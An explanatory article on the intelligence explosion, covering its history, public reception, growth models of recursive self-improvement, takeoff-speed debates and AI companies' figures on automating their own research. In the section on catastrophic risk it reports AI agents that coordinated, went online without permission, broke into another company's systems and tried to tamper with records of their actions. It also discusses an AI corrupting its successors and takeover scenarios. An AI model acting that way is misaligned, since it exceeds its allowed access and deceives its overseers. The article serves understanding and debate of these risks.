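# Fear of an intelligence explosion and its effect on attitudes to advanced AI

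## What an intelligence explosion is and how the idea reached the public

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems design better AI systems, each round faster than the last. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and many of them looked forward to such an explosion. Since 2014 the idea has appeared in bestselling books, in open letters with tens of thousands of signatures and, in September 2026, in national politics.

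### Terms

The process behind an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. For example, a company's current model might take a year to develop the next one, choosing the experiments, writing the training code and judging the results. If the next model does the same job in six months, and the one after that in three, the improvement is both recursive and accelerating. A programmer writing code faster with an AI assistant is a weaker case, because a person still decides what to build. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of the people who develop AI, falls between the two.

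Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, and a gradual one lasts several years or decades. A fast takeoff might end before a parliament finished hearings that it opened on the day AI reached human level.

The most advanced level is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but can do nothing else, so it does not qualify. A superintelligence would also outperform humans by that margin in law, biology, military planning and AI research.

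An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. People could live on in comfort and still have suffered an existential catastrophe if they could never again decide anything important. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity, as the Black Death may have done, would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 25% in September 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said less than 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, more than 95%. These numbers often aren't comparable, because people count different outcomes. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave about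 a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Either figure could be reported as his p(doom). Some people also assume that superintelligence will be built, while others don't make that assumption, and many give no time frame.

### Good, Vinge and the singularitarians

By 1951, Alan Turing expected that once machine thinking started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The idea of an explosion came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of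 the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

In 1965 Good gave the argument the form that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that some quotations omit. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the century. A machine's ability to design a better one does not guarantee that each step takes less time than the one before, and much of the later dispute over speed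 concerns this gap in his argument.

Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat reports a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should now be "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

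Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already brought dread to the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used "singularity" for the point past which existing models of the future stop working, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was vaguer but more extreme about the speed of the change. He wrote that the old rules might disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, afterward. His singularity was also broader than Good's explosion, because it could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from nothing.

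Vinge did not think anyone could prevent an intelligence explosion. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, work would continue because each advance brought economic and military advantages, and a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. He did not think confinement would work either, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of thinking time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He considered human extinction one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. But in the same essay he wrote of a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and compared people to someone starting an avalanche, who can still choose where to push.

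He also wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their stories millions of years ahead, but they now expected the future to become unknowable soon. This is an anecdote about one small profession, but it is an early report of how taking the prospect seriously affects someone's sense of the future.

In a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, calculated how fast an intelligence explosion could go. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems take over the research once they match people. The first doubling then takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed passes every finite level within four years. No real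 machine can do that, and the calculation assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. Still, anyone who accepts something like it will expect the final stage to be very sudden.

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted the singularity to happen. In 2000 he wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which presented it as a possible, non-mystical and beneficial event that adherents should work towards, and he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring it closer. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not make an AI benevolent, and he started working on how to build "friendly AI". The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field.

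Other singularitarians remained hopeful. The term dates from 1991, when it meant anyone who believed in a singularity; it later came to mean someone who works to bring one about safely. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the outlook, predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and repeated both dates in 2024. Those dates imply a gradual takeoff of about sixteen years. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil's smooth exponential curves are hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing and Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the event, although all three ideas were called the singularity. The journalist John Horgan called the vision religious rather than scientific and borrowed a joke about "the rapture for nerds". Kurzweil answered that he based his predictions on trends in data.

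### Bostrom's three speeds

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, came from the same hopeful circles. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile, traces his ideas to transhumanism, which it describes as a quasi-utopian movement and which he had joined two decades before the profile. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the fear in academic terms. He wrote that humans facing an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb".

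He sorted takeoffs by how long they last. As *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, sets them out, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The difference matters because it fixes which responses are feasible. Behind the labels is a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

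Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At the point Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort starts to come from the system itself. Ordinary technology is far below that point because it contributes little to its own improvement. The reading-group post gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search 10% faster. Google's own staff search for perhaps two minutes a day, so they would save only about 0.05% of their working time. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not rule out a slow one. The post's author went through the steps of his argument and did not find it convincing.

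Other writers define fast and slow takeoffs differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, call a takeoff of days, weeks or months fast and one of years or decades slow. People now mostly discuss a takeoff of about a year, which Bostrom calls "moderate" and recent writers mostly call fast, so two people who agree on the duration can still appear to disagree.

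### Out of the specialist circles

*Superintelligence* reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books in August 2014, but its famous readers mattered more than its sales. Elon Musk wrote that month that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates publicly recommended the book the following spring. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race, because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Hawking was describing an intelligence explosion, but the short remarks by Musk and Gates did not depend on one. The open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in January 2015 did not depend on one either. Its signatories, many of them AI researchers, asked for work on making AI safe and beneficial and made no forecast about how fast AI would advance.

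The next wave came in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In March the same institute published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Their complaint was about an out-of-control race between companies, not about machines improving themselves. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't mention how fast AI might advance, which probably helped it attract signatories who agreed on little else, including the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their support made the idea of extinction by AI ordinary news, and "p(doom)" spread from online forums into the press.

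Unlike the previous two texts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) told the public what an intelligence explosion would look like, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models above all to speed up AI research. *AI 2027* expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, a week of work with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, has AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the AI systems kill nearly everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep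 control.

*AI 2027* is less certain about timing than its title suggests. Its authors wrote that their guess for the pace could be up to about five times too fast or too slow, so the year from competent AI engineer to superhuman AI might be ten weeks or five years. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median dates were later, a point they added to the page in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". The AI Futures Project's reply to critics, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, explained the difference with an example. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance, none would belong in the most likely story. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and each would cause delay. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland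 on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

*AI 2027* reached a wider audience than any earlier account of an intelligence explosion. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and its authors appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast and the show of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. JD Vance, the US vice president, indicated in an interview that he had read it. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a hostile reply, quotes that interview to support its complaint that readers generally took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI.

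A video version by 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers-advice nonprofit, reached even more people. The nonprofit had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million. The average viewer watched 29% of the video, and the staff wrote that they had no good data on who was watching or whether it changed what anyone did. The scenario itself predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, partly because companies would keep the most alarming abilities secret and partly because it is hard for any issue to score highly in that poll, where climate change was then at 1%.

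In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book focuses more on danger than on speed. They write that developers train AI systems without being able to read or choose the resulting goals, and that a superintelligence with other goals would take the resources people need to live. They are sure it would win but do not claim to know how, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without foreseeing the moves. They want a worldwide halt to large-scale general AI development. The book made the *New York Times* bestseller list and split reviewers. One compared it to a Scientology manual. Steven Levy of *Wired* found its scenarios too bizarre to be true but added that he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

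A month later the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. Its only reference to timing was that leading companies aimed to build superintelligence within the coming decade. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. The demand had grown since 2023 from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date.

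By the summer of 2026 some of the people building AI were saying that the singularity was already under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", though he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. His description is closer to Kurzweil's idea of steady exponential growth than to Vinge's idea of a threshold beyond which the future can't be predicted.

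### Likelihood, danger and belief

Arguments about the intelligence explosion tend to confuse how likely a fast takeoff is with how dangerous it would be. The likelihood depends on how much AI research machines can do and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. The danger depends on whether people can control the resulting systems. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff both before and after he came to see it as dangerous. Christiano has long argued that takeoff will be more gradual than Yudkowsky expects, but he still gives even odds of an irreversibly bad outcome.

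The effects of believing in a fast takeoff are a matter for psychology and politics, and they could be the same whether the belief is true or false. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that no law could stop the singularity, but that a small push at the start might decide how it went. A reader could reasonably have responded by giving up or by working on that push.

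## The arguments for and against a fast transition

The case for a fast takeoff starts with the possibility that AI might take over AI research. The work happens almost entirely on computers, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as how well a new model predicts text. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies may well automate this research before most other kinds of work, since they know it best and would gain a large advantage over their competitors.

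### The feedback argument

A company that built an AI system as good as its best researchers could run as many copies as its chips allowed, in parallel and without a break. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that models used when attempting research tasks in a benchmark. Those runs lasted up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers at the leading companies. It also assumes that such a system would need no more computing power than today's systems do.

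This workforce would look for better ways to train and run AI. Whenever it found one, the same chips could run more researchers, or better ones, which would look for the next improvement. A company can use improved software almost at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. For that reason, recent writers mostly discuss an explosion from software alone.

Faster chips can run better chip-design programs, which help produce the next generation of chips, but people still do much of the design work. As AI does more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

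Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. An echo in a stairwell is also feedback, but it dies away because each reflection is weaker than the one before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, adds that gains over a few generations of AI don't show that the gains will keep compounding. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that an explosion, which Good had treated as certain, might not follow even if AI did all the research, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

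### A simple model

Economists have a standard equation for this problem, which recent writers have adapted to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

Growth rate of A = k · E · A^(−1/r)

The constant k sets the pace. More effort brings faster growth, but the last term shrinks as A rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The returns parameter, r, measures how quickly the ideas run out. Each time total research effort doubles, the software's efficiency doubles r times. At r = 2 it quadruples, and at r = 0.5 it rises by only about 40%.

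While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort (E) is proportional to software efficiency (A). The growth rate of A then becomes proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems, and every doubling takes the same time. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1, in which case the acceleration fades.

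Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on r:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | 160 months (about 13 years) |

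Most of the speed here comes from the feedback. With a fixed staff of human researchers and r = 1.2, the same ten doublings would take about a century.

The formula treats two researchers as exactly twice as productive as one. Chan and colleagues used a more flexible version, which gives research effort its own exponent. The averages they took from past AI research imply an r of about 1.4, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress then takes about five weeks. Their averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the output, although economists usually assume that it less than doubles output, because people duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled the output, and r were unchanged,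 the tenfold rise would take about 23 months.

In every version, r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve past the physical limits of computing. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r at the centre of the current debate with *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They reviewed the evidence on how much research effort improves AI software and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than eight months when r is 3.6 and more than four thousand years when r is 0.4.

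Davidson and Houlden guessed that a software explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the follow-up objected that many of the inputs were little better than guesses. Half of the inputs to one estimate, for instance, came from asking five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

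Data are scarce because hardly anyone has measured software progress frequently. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses computer chess partly because progress there has been measured frequently. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers working with Epoch AI, estimated r for three fields, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) started well below 1.

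Ho and Whitfill themselves put little trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate had been constant. The equation comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, and they were applying it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold.

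Another problem probably makes estimates of r too high. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some software improvements only help much at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the same research effort might achieve less. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

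The model also assumes that the number of researchers grows while their ability stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the model's result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That seems right, but it doesn't help estimate r, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth.

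### Chips, experiments and the remaining human work

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI workers. The limited supply of chips is probably the most serious objection to a software explosion, because a larger AI workforce would compete for the same stock. Ho and Whitfill guessed that chips account for about two thirds of what companies spend on research. On a standard assumption about how labour and chips combine, holding the number of chips fixed cuts the effective r to a third of its value. All their central estimates of r then fall below 1. At r = 0.6, the ten doublings in the table would take more than forty years.

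*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether extra labour can make up for missing chips, and its two models give opposite results. In the basic model, labour can replace chips quite easily. The other model assumes that frontier experiments get bigger as AI models do, which makes extra labour almost useless without a proportional increase in chips. More efficient software doesn't solve this problem. A given experiment then needs fewer chips, but companies can also train larger AI models, which require larger experiments.

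The speed of the transition then depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from experiments on small ones. They already do this to some extent, using published "scaling laws" to predict a large model's performance from a series of much smaller ones. A million AI researchers might get much better at it, or might discover that the important effects only appear at full size. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that could help answer this, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover. Even those might be inconclusive, because checking whether a small-scale discovery holds for the largest models requires a training run of that size.

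The tasks that AI can't do also limit how fast research can go. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times faster, however good the AI is at the rest. The usual reply is that the human share will shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out a model in which greater efficiency gets more research out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Davidson and three economists have also shown that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. No one has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

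Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. In their model, this happens if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough calculation puts the current figure at about 9%, and they think it has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the possible bottlenecks and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

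### The time each round takes

Some steps in AI research take time no matter how many researchers work on them. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more. At r = 2, the tenth doubling in the table takes four days, which is impossible if every improvement needs a new training run.

Ord centred his analysis on this limit. He calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time. Yudkowsky's four-year calculation, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already made in 1985, works only if the generation time can shrink without limit. If it has any minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds fit into four years, and since each round adds a finite amount, the total stays finite.

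This is a mathematical result about infinity, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects infinite intelligence. But it does change the likely shape of an explosion. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a steady but much higher rate once the generation time could fall no further, and then level off as AI approached some ceiling. The ceiling might be well below the best intelligence that physics allows.

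The speed of that middle stretch would depend on how short the rounds can get. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the long training runs. But Ord doubts that the quickest loops alone can produce large gains. For example, an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains will probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

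### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that the prediction of an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't given strong enough evidence for it. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s.

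That is a steep rise, but it doesn't mean that r was low. Over those decades research effort grew by about 7% a year and chip density by about 35% a year, which makes r about 5. Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Chip progress never became explosive, because better chips didn't produce more chip designers, whereas in the software argument better AI systems do produce more AI researchers. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get much harder to find. The disputed estimates of r are meant to measure how much harder they get in AI research.

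Thorstad also points to cases, such as chess, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly linearly. But this pattern depends on the scale used to measure performance. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so each rise of a given size multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same amount. Measured by those odds, chess programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, so the linear trend is weak evidence against an explosion, and an exponential trend on some other scale would be equally weak evidence for one.

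### Brains, geniuses and spare chips

Some arguments for speed don't rely on growth models. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what a mind gains by investing its thinking in improving how it thinks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises his definition of an explosion as what happens when such investments bring accelerating returns. His best evidence comes from evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon while chimpanzees make simple tools. Natural selection enlarged the human brain within a few million years, apparently without each step becoming drastically harder.

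Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technology, so the ability to build rockets could appear suddenly as a by-product. AI companies work directly and continually on useful abilities, which should make the gains smoother. Other critics attribute much of humanity's technological progress to culture, since humans had brains of about the modern size for well over a hundred thousand years before they built a rocket.

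Yudkowsky also argues that people overestimate the gap in intelligence between an average person and a genius. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he says, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, so an AI that reaches the village idiot's level will soon pass Einstein's. The evidence from chess and mathematics is mixed. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, but it took another thirty years for one to beat the world champion in a match. Progress in mathematics was much faster. In 2021 the best language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong, and four years later AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

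An older argument for a fast transition is that if the world already had plenty of unused chips and lacked only the right program, whoever wrote that program could run millions of copies the same day. This looks less likely than when people first proposed it, because AI companies now buy as many chips as they can and use them to build each model. But a weaker version still holds, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training a model therefore has enough chips to run a very large number of copies.

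### Hanson and Christiano against a sudden jump

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that one project, perhaps a small team, could find the right design and pull far ahead of everyone else in days or weeks. Hanson thought Yudkowsky misunderstood innovation. He argued that most progress consists of many small improvements made in many places, and that what people call intelligence is mostly a large collection of useful knowledge and tools. He expected a project that tried to produce all of it alone to fall behind others that traded with and copied each other.

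Like Yudkowsky, Hanson thought change could be fast. He had noticed that farming and then industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, and thought the next such transition might make it double about every month. They disagreed mainly about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

Both Yudkowsky and Hanson can find support in what has happened since. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, and after three days of training it beat the program that had defeated a human champion the year before. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple general method can replace much accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is a single game. The language models that followed learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected, but a few general designs worked for a wide range of tasks. No company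 has yet pulled far ahead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

Christiano argues in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it but already extremely valuable. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even this gradual transition would be the fastest economic change in history.

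Yudkowsky doubts that this warning would appear in the economy. Some abilities may be worth little until they cross a threshold, and laws and old habits could keep powerful AI out of most industries until very late. In 2021 the two men looked for a prediction on which their views differed. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this result should about double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. That is a modest shift, based on one field where a computer can often check the answers.

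### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a more basic objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He denied that intelligence is a quantity a brain or a program can simply have more of. He argued that a person's abilities depend on a body, an upbringing and a civilisation full of books and tools, and that most people with very high IQs don't achieve anything extraordinary. In his view, the same surroundings would soon limit a cleverer AI.

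Yudkowsky replied that surroundings can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't grow up to do science. Chollet's comparison may also apply less well to AI research than to fields such as biology. An AI system can test many software changes without a body or a laboratory, but testing an idea in biology may mean waiting for cells to grow.

Chollet also argued that science is already a self-improving system, because it produces computers and instruments that help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he thinks it advances at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists and the money they spend grow exponentially. This is a reasonable account of diminishing returns, but scientific discoveries have never increased the number of scientists in proportion. If AI could do the research, discoveries would add researchers in proportion, and the past pace of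 science would be a poor guide to its future pace.

### From fast to catastrophic

A fast takeoff could be harmless, and it could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff would lead to catastrophe has to believe several other things about it.

One assumption behind the case for a fast transition is that faster AI progress would extend to abilities that matter outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as finding more efficient training methods, from "broad" ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could improve rapidly without the broad ones. Much recent progress has come in mathematics and programming, where a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Ord suggests that performance may level off in areas where there is no way to check the answers. Even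 a superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make special materials.

Another argument against a fast transition is that people would fail to control the systems, which might have goals their developers didn't intend and which safeguards might not contain. Weaker systems provide some evidence for this. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, roughly 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to be working separately on computer-security tests. Instead, they coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. These agents were far from superintelligent and didn't cause a catastrophe, but they got past limits their developers had set.

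According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), several writers say that there are many separate paths to disaster, and that critics often misread the case for worry as a single chain in which every step has to hold. Some of these paths hardly depend on whether AI has the wrong goals. An AI that does exactly what its owners want could still help them seize power, and a government that feared losing a race could start a war before anyone had built a superintelligence.

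Speed makes most of these dangers worse. In a gradual takeoff, people could see moderately powerful systems go wrong before very powerful ones arrived, but larger jumps from one model to the next would remove that warning. There would also be less time to correct errors. If progress were ten times as fast as now, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace. Defences that depend on the physical world would suffer most. AI might help to design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

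Testing inside a company also takes time, and staff who have only a few weeks between generations may let a system design its successor before they understand its faults. Ord worries that one AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might also speed up safety research, but they note that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems reliably is still an unsolved problem.

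Finally, a fast takeoff gives a larger lead to whoever is first. Today a four-month gap between two developers means four months of progress. If the leader were moving ten times as fast, the same gap would mean more than three years of progress at today's pace, perhaps enough to turn a small military advantage into a decisive one. A rival that expected this might attack before the lead grew.

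## Records of AI speeding up its own development

Most estimates of how quickly AI could improve itself are based on the history of research done by people. Since 2025 the leading AI companies have used their own models to help build the next ones, and in 2026 some published figures on the results. The companies chose which figures to release, and the figures measure different things.

### Anthropic's figures on code and research

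The best-known record is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Later figures are higher. Infobae, a news site that covered Anthropic's October securities filing, reported that Claude's share of the code was over 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If this multiple and the earlier one count the same thing, daily code per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, though few would claim that productivity rose as much.

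In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is closer to what the theory describes than a count of code is, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a quarter of the work need not produce a quarter of the progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

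*When AI builds itself* also describes tests of individual research skills. In one, Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as a speedup of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

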